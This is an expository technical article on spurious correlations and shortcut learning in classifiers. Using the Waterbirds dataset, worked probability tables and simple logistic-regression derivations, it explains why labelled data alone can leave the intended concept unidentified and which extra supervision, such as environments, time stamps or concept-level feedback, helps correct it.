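# Learning from misleading correlations: why labelled data alone can teach a model the wrong concept, and what extra supervision corrects it

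## What a misleading correlation is

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes. Developers usually build one by collecting pictures, having people label them, and running a training procedure that adjusts the program (the *model*) until its answers match the labels. The model can match the labels by detecting something other than the labelled object. If most photographs of ducks show water, a model that detects water will classify most ducks correctly, but it will misclassify a duck in a field.

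Water is a *spurious feature* here, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label stands for. Its link with the label is a *spurious correlation*, or misleading correlation. The bird is the *core feature*, the property that the label stands for. Researchers study the same fault under several names, including shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that each community mostly cites its own work.

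Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds, a popular test dataset, to contain this fault (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues state only the total, 4,795 pictures, and the size of the smallest of the four groups formed by bird type and background, 56. *ExMap* (2024) and *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022) both give the sizes of all four.

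| Bird | Background | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

A rule that labels a picture "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" otherwise is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures, or 95.0%, even though it uses no information about the bird itself. (Labelling every picture "landbird" would be right on 76.8%.) The background rule is wrong on the other 240 pictures, where the bird and background don't match.

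### Averages and groups

Each row of the table is a *group*: all examples that share both a class and a value of the spurious feature. *Standard training* takes no notice of groups. It chooses the model parameters θ that make the average loss on the training examples as small as possible,

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label, f the model, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The usual name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Every picture has equal weight in the sum, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of it. *Worst-group accuracy* is a stricter measure: compute the accuracy in each group separately and keep the lowest.

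Average accuracy can be much higher than accuracy in the worst group. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study of correcting classifiers through short written descriptions of their errors, reports 96.0% average accuracy on Waterbirds for standard training and 63.4% in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues, using a different network, had found 97.3% and 60.0%. The background rule scores zero in two of the groups, so both models must use the bird to some extent.

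The size of the gap depends a good deal on how the model is trained, and 63.4% is a fairly mild result. The same table in *Clarify* includes another research team's run of standard training on the same kind of network, with accuracy of 93.5% on average and 7.9% in the worst group, which is close to the result of classifying by background alone. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

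An ordinary test would hide this, because developers usually test on a random part of their data, which Delzer and Bender note tends to contain the same misleading correlation as the rest. Sagawa and colleagues avoided the problem by putting half of each class on each background in their validation and test sets. They then weighted the groups by their shares of the training data when calculating the average. With that weighting, a model could fail on every waterbird on land and its average would drop by only 1.2 points.

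The background and the bird both fit most of the labels, so a developer who wants to correct the model has to add information. *Instance-level supervision* adds it one example at a time, for instance by attaching a *group label* to each of the 4,795 pictures, marking the region where the bird is, or collecting new photographs in which background and species no longer go together. *Concept-level feedback* is a single statement about a *concept*, a property that a person can name and that many examples share. For example, "ignore the background" applies to every picture at once. Lee and colleagues argue that instance-level methods need annotation on a scale comparable to the original training data, and that concept-level feedback could require far less.

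### Faults that look similar

A spurious correlation differs from label noise, which means wrong labels, because it can exist even when every label is correct. ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, has label noise in its class "kit fox", the name of one species. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that 92% of the pictures in that class show young foxes of other species. If a model learns "young fox" from them, its mistake comes from the labels. Waterbirds also seems to have some label noise. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021), which follows the original grouping of species, includes the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee and the Eastern Towhee among its seabirds, though all three live on land. A careless text search is a plausible cause, since terns are on the list of seabirds and all three names contain the letters "tern",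 but this is a guess. Correcting the labels would fix that error but leave the correlation with the background in place.

Overfitting is harder to separate from reliance on a spurious correlation. A model overfits when it fits accidents of its training pictures that would not recur in a fresh sample from the same source, whereas a spurious correlation would recur. The two occur together on Waterbirds. The standard model of Sagawa and colleagues correctly labelled 100% of the training pictures in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but what it learned from those 56 carried over poorly to new ones. Suppressing the overfitting does not remove the reliance on the background. When Sagawa and colleagues penalised large parameters strongly enough that the model could no longer fit all the training pictures, average test accuracy stayed at 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7%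 on the training pictures and 21.3% on the test pictures.

Data leakage means that the data contain information that will be missing in real use, such as a field in a hospital record that the doctor filled in after the diagnosis, or the same photograph in both the training and the test set. The background of a bird photograph is not a leak, because every future photograph will have one too, although its relation to the bird can change. Some cases could count as either leakage or a misleading correlation, such as the classifiers Delzer and Bender mention that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

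A model may also do badly on a subgroup that is merely hard or rare, with no misleading cue involved, because the pictures are blurred or resemble another class, or because it has seen too few of them. Low accuracy in a subgroup therefore does not establish that the model relies on a spurious feature. In *Clarify*, Lee and colleagues do not make this distinction consistently. They searched ImageNet for groups on which a standard model fails and found 31. Their abstract calls these "hard subpopulations", but a table lists them as spurious features, and they take the low accuracy as a sign that the model relies on spurious correlations.

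For some entries this is convincing. The model recognises sliding doors in buildings but fails on those of cars, which seldom occur in that class in the training set. Other entries are less convincing, such as "tea cup" for the class "cup" and "shaggy dog" for "briard", which is a shaggy breed. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that researchers use to classify hair as blond or not, participants in the *Clarify* user study noticed that models misclassify "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" people. The paper counts this as a newly found spurious correlation, but it looks more like ambiguity about which hair counts as blond.

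An experiment can distinguish these cases by changing the suspected feature and leaving everything else the same. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst did this in 1907 with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when it could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when it could not, although the questions were no harder. It had been relying on the questioner's posture as a cue. The same test is easy on Waterbirds, because anyone can paste one bird onto both backgrounds and see whether the model's answer changes. It takes more work with ordinary photographs, because you can't simply remove a feature such as a car's door from the picture.

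### The same feature in different uses

The Waterbirds dataset rests on the assumption that the background is irrelevant to the class, as Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. In the training set, 23.2% of the birds are waterbirds, but the share is 85.2% among pictures with a water background and 1.6% among those with a land background. A field ornithologist working where proportions like these hold would not make that assumption, because ignoring the habitat would mean losing good evidence, especially when the bird is distant or half hidden.

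Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training on Waterbirds with a method that minimises the loss of the worst group, and tuned both. Standard training reached 97.0% accuracy on average and 63.7% in the worst group, while the alternative reached 93.5% and 91.4%. The average is weighted by the training proportions, so it estimates accuracy in a place where habitat keeps its old link with species. In that place, the model that relies on the background is better by 3.5 points. In a zoo, it may well be worse. The correlation is misleading in the Waterbirds test set by design, because the backgrounds are split evenly within each class and so carry no information about the bird.

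Chest X-rays are a less artificial case. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of models that detect pneumonia in images from three American hospitals. A model had learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Technicians in different hospitals place it slightly differently, and pneumonia is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others. The token's position therefore indicates the hospital, which in turn indicates how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. This helps the model as long as the same hospitals supply images in the same proportions. It doesn't help with patients at a fourth hospital, or distinguish sick from healthy patients within one hospital if the technicians there always put the token in the same spot.

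A correlation can also be reliable and still be one that the developer doesn't want the model to use. Online abuse disproportionately targets minority groups, so the mention of such a group predicts that a comment is toxic. A filter that uses this correlation will penalise innocent comments in which people mention that they belong to one of these groups.

Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. In 126 papers the reason was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. Only 12 gave a reason based on causation. (A paper could give more than one reason.) Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends on who is judging. That seems slightly too strong. People choose the task and where the model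 will be used, but once they have chosen, they can use data to test whether the background still predicts the bird there.

### Causal and practical definitions

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it reflects chance or a third variable and neither quantity influences the other. Some machine-learning papers use similar definitions. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes features that predict the label in training without a causal relation to the task, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes features that are predictive of a concept but not causally necessary for it. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) is stricter and accepts only the direct causes of the label, because their relation to the label survives any outside interference with the inputs. Effects of the label, such as symptoms, lose their relation to it as soon as something else acts on them.

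The strict version gives awkward results for pictures. Webbed feet do not make a bird a waterbird; the species accounts for the feet. A shadow on the lung is an effect of pneumonia. If only direct causes count, both features are excluded along with the lake and the metal token. One can reply that the label is an annotator's verdict, caused by what the annotator sees. This reply works when somebody read the label off the picture, but not when a diagnosis came from a laboratory test.

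The practical definition drops causes and looks at what persists. In the wording of *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), roughly, a correlation is spurious if one does not expect it to hold in future as it has held so far. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) puts this in symbols. Split the input into a part c and a part s. Part c is core and part s spurious if

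p_train(c | y) = p_test(c | y), but p_train(s | y) ≠ p_test(s | y).

In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear against a water background in training, but only 50% do in the test set, though the birds in both sets come from the same collection. The background is highly predictive of the label in the training data, which is why a model can learn to rely on it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), obscures this point by defining a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label.

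There is a short derivation of what reliance on such a feature costs, in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). Let h be the model's numerical prediction, and let h̄ be the same prediction averaged over the spurious feature while the core feature stays fixed. Under the conditions of use,

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The last term is the variation that the spurious feature adds to the output. It is never negative, so averaging the feature out cannot make the predictions worse. The proof assumes that, when the model is in use, the spurious feature gives no information about y beyond what the core feature gives. Real features rarely meet this condition. According to the paper, unstable features can also carry information that stays valid, and the argument covers only the part that has lost its relation to the label. Habitat in the wild is probably a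 mixture of both.

Bell and Wang give an example on which the two definitions disagree. The range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not alter the light, so the correlation is spurious by the causal definition. But it is also very dependable, so someone predicting tides could reasonably keep moonlight as an input.

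The practical definition seems more useful for building a classifier, but it does not specify which future conditions count. No feature keeps its relation to the label under every conceivable distribution of data, and Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely state which distributions they have in mind. Relying on whatever was stable in the past can fail too. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple example using training data from several *environments*, parts of the data that each come from one set of conditions. A method that looks for stability across these environments selects a stable predictor that does worse on new data. The procedure in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds candidate features automatically, but a person still has to inspect them and make a "domain-informed judgment"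 about which to remove. That person needs to know where the model will be used and what will still hold there, which a set of labelled pictures does not show.

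## When the labels do not say which feature is meant

Suppose that every waterbird in a training set appears on water and every landbird on land. The label "waterbird" could then stand for the bird or for the water, and both readings fit every picture. A training algorithm computes its model from the pictures and labels alone, so it returns the same model whichever reading the annotators had in mind. If it picks the right one, that is luck, or the algorithm's *inductive bias* happened to suit the case. (Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another that fits the training data as well.)

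Adding counterexamples doesn't always help. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) construct a dataset where two candidate features disagree in about a third of the examples, but the data still don't show which feature to trust.

### Two processes that produce the same data

The example imitates a common test problem in which researchers colour handwritten digits. Each example has a shape (0 or 1), a colour (red or green, standing for 0 and 1) and a label (0 or 1). The shape matches the label in 75% of the examples and the colour matches it in 85%. Lin and colleagues describe two ways such data could arise.

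In the first case, shape is the stable feature. A coin toss decides the shape, and the label copies the shape with probability 0.75. The colour copies the label with probability 0.8 in one half of the data and 0.9 in the other, so 0.85 overall. In the second case, colour is the stable feature. A coin toss decides the colour, and the label copies the colour with probability 0.85. The shape copies the label with probability 0.8 in one half and 0.7 in the other, so 0.75 overall.

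Under both processes, whether the shape matches the label is independent of whether the colour does, so the probabilities multiply. Both features match in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of the examples, only the shape in 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, only the colour in 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, and neither in 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. The same multiplication gives the figures for each half separately.

| What matches the label | All data, either process | Shape stable, 1st half | Shape stable, 2nd half | Colour stable, 1st half | Colour stable, 2nd half |
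|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.6375 | 0.6000 | 0.6750 | 0.6800 | 0.5950 |
| Shape only | 0.1125 | 0.1500 | 0.0750 | 0.1200 | 0.1050 |
| Colour only | 0.2125 | 0.2000 | 0.2250 | 0.1700 | 0.2550 |
| Neither | 0.0375 | 0.0500 | 0.0250 | 0.0300 | 0.0450 |

Each pair of halves averages to the same column. A learner given the pooled data can use only that column, and a larger sample would just make the estimates of its four numbers more precise.

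Standard training will produce a model that relies on colour, because when shape and colour disagree, colour matches the label in 0.2125/0.325, or 65%, of cases. This works well if colour is stable. If shape is the stable feature and colour later matches the label only 10% of the time, as in Lin and colleagues' tests, the model will be wrong 90% of the time. A model that relies on shape runs the same risk if colour is the stable feature.

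If each example is marked with the half it came from, the learner can easily identify the stable feature. If shape is stable, it matches the label in 75% of the examples in each half, while colour's match rate rises from 80% in the first half to 90% in the second. If colour is stable, its match rate is 85% in both halves, while shape's falls from 80% to 70%.

Most people would choose shape without looking at the halves, because they already know that a digit is a shape. That knowledge comes from outside the table. Lin and colleagues also built a reversed version of the dataset from real digits, with colour as the stable feature, and a method that did well on the usual version failed on it.

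### The general theorem

Theorem 1 of *ZIN* extends the example to other distributions. It assumes that the label y depends on invariant features x_v and independent noise. Lin and colleagues use the strict causal definition of invariance, which counts only the direct causes of the label. The learner observes an input that mixes x_v with spurious features x_s without losing either, much as a photograph combines bird and background. The examples come from several environments, with no record of which example came from which environment. The only other condition is that the joint probability of x_s and y is not zero.

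By the theorem, there is then always a different assignment of roles that makes some formerly spurious feature invariant and generates exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels.

The proof reverses the order in which things happen. In the simplest case, with a single invariant feature, draw x_s first, from its overall distribution. Then draw y from its distribution given x_s, and finally draw x_v from its distribution given both. Each of the last two draws can use a uniform random number and the inverse of a cumulative distribution function, so the new process has the required form, a function of earlier quantities and independent noise. Multiplying the steps gives

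P(x_s) · P(y | x_s) · P(x_v | y, x_s) = P(x_v, x_s, y),

which is the original distribution. If there are several invariant features, the proof exchanges just one of them for the spurious ones.

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for every distribution, so the theorem does not show how often the ambiguity matters in practice. The reversed process may be absurd, such as one in which a photograph's background determines the bird's species. But the theorem does show that no algorithm can be right for every process that could have produced its data.

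The proof reproduces the pooled distribution but does not construct environments in which the match rate of the feature newly classed as spurious varies. This is usually easy to do, because a pooled match rate of 75% can be the average of 80% and 70%, as in the digit example. The exception, which matters for Waterbirds, is a pooled match rate of 100%, because it requires a rate of 100% in every environment.

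### Environments as extra information

The idea of using environments in this way predates *ZIN*. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the example of cow photographs from two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. The difference shows that the link between cows and pasture varies. Researchers usually destroy this kind of evidence by shuffling their data. For example, the original NIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, but MNIST, the popular version, mixes the writers evenly between the training and test sets.

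Invariant risk minimization looks for a representation Φ of the input such that a single classifier w on top of it is the best possible in every environment at once:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w minimising Rᵉ(·∘Φ) in every environment e,

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. Take the digits with shape as the stable feature. A model that uses only the shape should give 75% probability to the matching label in both halves. A model that uses only the colour should give 80% in one half and 90% in the other, so no single classifier is best in both, and the constraint excludes it. This needs a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as squared error. If the loss only counted right and wrong answers, "follow the colour" would be the best use of the colour in both halves, and the constraint would not catch it.

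Solving one optimisation inside another takes a lot of computation, so the paper instead uses a penalty that grows when a small rescaling of the model's output would reduce the loss in some environment. This simplified version is less dependable, and one of the cases where it fails in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* is a two-feature problem much like the one above. The shape mismatches the label in 10% of examples in both training environments, while the colour mismatches it in 20% of examples in one environment and 25% in the other.

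Lin and colleagues ask for less than a list of environments. They assume that each example comes with an extra variable Z, such as the time or place at which somebody took the photograph. Their algorithm searches for the way of sorting examples by Z that makes the chosen features look as unstable as possible, and keeps the features that stay stable even then. Write ρ(Z) for such a sorting, and H(Y | X) for the uncertainty about the label that remains once X is known (its conditional entropy). Z has to meet two conditions:

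1. H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ. Once the invariant features are known, Z adds nothing about the label.
2. For each spurious feature X_s there is some ρ with H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C > 0. Some sorting by Z exposes that feature as unstable.

In the digit example with shape stable, let Z record which half of the data an example comes from. Given the shape, the uncertainty about the label is 0.811 bits, whether or not Z is also known. Given the colour, it is 0.610 bits in the pooled data and 0.595 bits on average within the halves. The difference that shows colour to be the unstable feature is therefore only about 0.014 bits, which would be hard to detect in a small sample.

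Lin and colleagues prove that under these conditions, and with a suitable weight on the penalty, their procedure selects exactly the invariant features. The proof also assumes that the model is flexible enough, that adding another feature cannot hide the instability of a spurious one, and that every feature carries some information the others lack. They also show that both conditions on Z are necessary in this setting. The procedure discards invariant features if Z violates the first condition and keeps spurious ones if Z violates the second. The proofs cover features that are already separate quantities, or linear mixtures of them, but not features that a network must first extract from pixels, as it must with photographs. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

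Time stamps can be enough extra information to reduce a model's reliance on a misleading correlation. In a simulation where the strength of the spurious link changed halfway through, standard training reached 57.3% accuracy in the worst of four test environments. Lin and colleagues' method, whose only extra information was the time of each example, reached 85.4%. Invariant risk minimization, which was given the half each example came from, reached 85.5%.

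Other variables break the first condition. Causes and effects of the label break it because they carry information about the label that the invariant features lack, as does the label itself. The serial number of each example also breaks it, because sorting examples into environments one by one can make any feature look unstable. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) proves a related result for REx, a method that penalises differences in loss between environments. If every environment holds a single example, REx can fail to identify the invariant feature with probability at least 1/4.

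The choice of variable also mattered on real satellite data, where the task was to classify land cover in Africa after training on other continents. Standard training reached 58.3%. Lin and colleagues' method reached 62.5% when it sorted by climate and 66.1% when it sorted by latitude and longitude. They say climate did worse because it helps to predict land cover, which violates their first condition.

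The theorem supports the claim that inputs and labels alone can fail to determine what the label means. It doesn't show that a person has to add group labels to the examples, because some extra information is recorded automatically, such as the time and place a picture was taken.

### Information already in the input

Several researchers from the *ZIN* team later showed, in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023), that the extra variable may be unnecessary. Their method looks within the input for a feature that is independent of the label but connected with the spurious features, and sorts the examples by it. If the digits in one half of the data had thicker strokes, for instance, stroke thickness would indicate which half each digit came from.

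Their proof assumes *faithfulness*, which means that two quantities are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, never because two influences happen to cancel exactly. Tan and colleagues say that their result is compatible with Theorem 1, and this seems right. The reversed process still generates the same data, but it would connect the independent part of the input with the label through the spurious feature, and a second influence would have to cancel that connection exactly. Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about most natural processes, but it concerns how the data arose, and the pooled distribution cannot confirm it.

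An assumption about the learner can also help identify the intended feature. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) sorts the examples by whether the spurious feature agrees with the label. This requires knowing the spurious feature in advance or having a reference model that relies on it. In practice, the reference model is trained in the standard way. If it relies mostly on the core feature, the sorting can instead split the examples by whether the core feature agrees with the label.

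### How much environments must differ

Having several environments does not help if the misleading correlation is equally strong in all of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove this for a linear model with normally distributed features, in which environments differ only in how the spurious features follow the label. If there is no such difference, no amount of data identifies the stable features. If there is one, and it touches every spurious direction, the number of examples needed per environment grows in proportion to

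k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions of the input, k the number that are stable, |E| the number of environments, and γ the size of the difference between them. Halving the number of environments doubles the requirement, whereas halving the difference quadruples it. In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that the method identified from 20% to 100%.

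Varying every spurious direction generally takes at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, although fewer can suffice when the spurious variation has a simple structure. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small examples in which two different sets of features both look stable across two environments, and a third environment is needed to tell them apart. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds that spurious features must not be able to compensate exactly for a stable feature the model leaves out.

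Zhou and colleagues also report results on Waterbirds, but these are weaker evidence for their point. Worst-group accuracy under invariant risk minimization rose from 74% with a "low diversity" version of the data to 86% with a "high diversity" version. But they created the second version by reducing the strength of the shared bias from 0.9 to 0, which removes the misleading correlation. Standard training, which does not use environments, gained even more, from 68% to 84%.

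Even when the data identify the stable feature, finding it may take too long. For some specially built datasets, an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that found the feature would also solve a problem assumed to be hard. The result depends on that unproved assumption and on the construction of the datasets. Still, it means that failing to find the right feature does not prove that the data lack it.

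### Models with equal scores

In the version of the digit example where shape is the stable feature, a model that uses shape scores ten points lower on data from the same source as the training data than one that uses colour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. Their medical example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the image does not show, in which case the most accurate model has to use them.

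D'Amour and colleagues mainly study a different situation, in which many models score equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source, not used in training) but behave differently elsewhere. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return any of these models. In their simplest example, infections early in an epidemic grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a patient stays infectious. The early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 4 days fits them exactly as well as 0.35 with 10 days, since both give 0.25, but such pairs can lead to forecasts of the peak that differ by orders of magnitude.

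To look for the same effect in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained one network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They found a wider spread in 100 versions of the language model BERT trained to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions' agreement with human ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

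These experiments show that a held-out score does not determine how a model will behave in other conditions, but they are less informative about why. All 50 image classifiers lost more than 50 points on pixelated pictures, so most of the failure is common to every run, and the random seed accounts for only a small part. D'Amour and colleagues do call their test conservative, because changing the seed explores only some of the models that the procedure could return. Variation between seeds also does not prove that the training data lacked the information needed to choose between models, since the learner may have failed to use it.

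### Waterbirds contains the answer

Waterbirds allows a direct check, because its makers decided what the label means. They assigned labels by species, so the bird matches the label in every picture. The probable errors in the grouping don't change this, since a given species always gets the same label. Counted in the same way as the digits, the training set looks like this:

| What matches the label | Pictures | Share |
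|---|---|---|
| Bird and background | 4,555 | 95.0% |
| Bird only | 240 | 5.0% |
| Background only | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 0 | 0% |

In the digit example, the colour matched the label and the shape did not in 21% of the examples, while the reverse was true in 11%. In Waterbirds, the bird matches the label in every picture, including those where the background does not. Its link to the label is therefore the same however the pictures are divided into environments. Once the bird is known, the background adds no information about the label.

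The guarantee for Lin and colleagues' method does not cover cases where a core feature predicts the label perfectly. The method detects a spurious feature by how much sorting the examples reduces uncertainty about the label, and a perfect core feature leaves no uncertainty to reduce. Lin and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, because real labels usually contain some noise. A feature that predicts the label perfectly is not necessarily a core feature, since ink marks or a copyright tag could also match a label perfectly. In Waterbirds, perfect prediction identifies the bird as the core feature because the background fails to predict the label on 240 pictures.

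Yet standard training still does badly in the worst group. Missing information in the labels cannot explain this, because a rule that uses only the bird fits every training picture, unlike the background rule. But a large network can also fit every training label by using the background for most pictures and memorising the 240 exceptions. Which solution a network ends up near depends on its inductive bias, including any preference for features that are easy to detect.

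## Why training prefers the misleading feature

A two-input model is enough to show how training can make a model rely on a spurious feature despite counterexamples like the 240 in Waterbirds.

### A worked example with two features

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature c always equals y. The spurious feature s has size 3 and is less reliable: it equals 3y in 95% of the examples and −3y in the other 5%, the counterexamples. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, gives each feature a weight and adds up the results,

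f = w_c·c + w_s·s,

and predicts the sign of f. The product yf is the *margin*. It is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), shrinks as it grows.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, starts here with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. At zero weights, the step for each weight is half the average of y times its feature:

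- core: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- spurious: 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35

After one small step of rate r, the weights are 0.5r and 1.35r. The margin on a counterexample is then

0.5r − 3 × 1.35r = 0.5r − 4.05r = −3.55r,

so the model misclassifies it, although the core feature alone would have given the right answer. The size of the spurious feature counts twice, once in the step and again in the output. If s had size 1 instead of 3, the margin would be 0.5r − 0.45r, and the model would be right on every example after the first step.

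### What longer training does

Continued training slowly corrects this model. An example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its margin. This factor is 0.5 at the start and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. As the ordinary examples reach high margins, they lose influence and the counterexamples gain it. With r = 0.1, the model is still wrong on the counterexamples after 100 steps and begins to get them right after about 230.

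When some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on this loss tends towards the direction of the *maximum-margin* solution. This is the smallest set of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Here there are two conditions, one for ordinary examples and one for counterexamples:

w_c + 3w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − 3w_s ≥ 1.

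Adding the two conditions gives w_c ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, which gives the spurious feature no weight. This holds even if there is only one counterexample. Without any counterexamples, only the first condition applies, and the smallest solution is w_c = 0.1 and w_s = 0.3, which relies mostly on the spurious feature.

Training approaches this solution extremely slowly, because the core weight grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The spurious feature's contribution to the output settles at about 1.5, and at r = 0.1 it takes more than 50 million steps for the core feature to contribute ten times as much.

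Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the same four combinations of label and spurious feature as an abstract version of cows and camels on grass and sand. They point out that the maximum-margin result makes the failure on real pictures puzzling. They identify slow training as one of two causes, but it can't be the only one, because they also found the failure in maximum-margin classifiers. They turned pictures of digits into long lists of numbers and added a number to each for the background colour. As the agreement between colour and label in training rose from 50% to 100%, the classifier's accuracy on test data with the colours reversed fell steadily.

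### Memorising the exceptions

The two-feature example leaves out the many incidental details of a real picture. Suppose that each of k counterexamples also has a detail of its own, of size q, that occurs in no other example. The model can now use the spurious feature for the ordinary examples and fit each exception through its private detail, with a weight v. The maximum-margin problem becomes

minimise w_c² + w_s² + k·v², subject to w_c + 3w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − 3w_s + q·v ≥ 1,

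and its solution is

3w_s = 1 / (1 + 1/9 + 4k/q²), w_c = 1 − 3w_s.

With five counterexamples and q = 10, the spurious feature contributes 0.76 to the margin of an ordinary example and the core feature contributes 0.24. Every training example still has a margin of exactly 1. A new counterexample lacks the memorised details, so its margin is 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52 and the model gets it wrong. More training won't help, because this is already the maximum-margin solution. Its sum of squared weights is 0.24, compared with 1 for the solution that uses only the core feature.

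A picture has many thousands of numbers, and irregularities of size 1 in just a hundred of them form a vector of length 10, so a detail of that size is not unusual. In this example, the spurious feature outweighs the core feature whenever q² is more than 4.5 times the number of counterexamples. Counterexamples are therefore easiest to memorise when they are few and the input is rich in detail.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, prove a more general result in which the details come from random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with a core feature that always predicted the label, a spurious feature ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly. On test data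 where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%. It classified about 90% of the test examples that fitted the spurious rule correctly, but only about 30% of those that broke it.

### Model size

Model size may matter too, since a larger model can memorise more training examples. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this on CelebA, the dataset of celebrity faces, where blond men are the rare group. (*Overparameterization* means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit every training example.) They gave each group equal total weight in the loss, so that the few blond men counted as much as the many dark-haired ones. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in the group it did worst on. Networks large enough to fit all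 the training data misclassified more than 60% of the images in their worst group, although their average accuracy was better.

The same pattern appeared on Waterbirds with a different type of model, a logistic regression on features from a pre-trained network. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a model that used only 90 features and could not fit all the training pictures. Among models that could, the lowest was 42.4%.

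These results concern the reweighted loss, though they are often taken to mean that large models rely more on spurious features. With standard training, models of every size did badly on the worst group. Small models did better only when the loss gave more weight to the rare groups, because they could not reduce that loss by memorising examples. Reweighting loses its effect once a model can fit every training example, because the maximum-margin solution depends on which examples are in the training set, not on their weights.

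Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours models that memorise as few examples as possible. In their theory, a model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the exceptions to the correlation, whereas one that uses the core feature has to memorise a fixed share of all the examples, because the core feature is noisy. If so, removing ordinary examples should help. When they cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data, a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%.

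The theory doesn't fit Waterbirds exactly, because the bird determines the label in every picture. But a model has to work out the species from pixels, and its estimate can be noisy. A model also doesn't have to be large to memorise the exceptions. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, a model with 300 weights memorised them when trained on 1,000 examples, even though the core feature had no noise.

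### What makes a feature easy to learn

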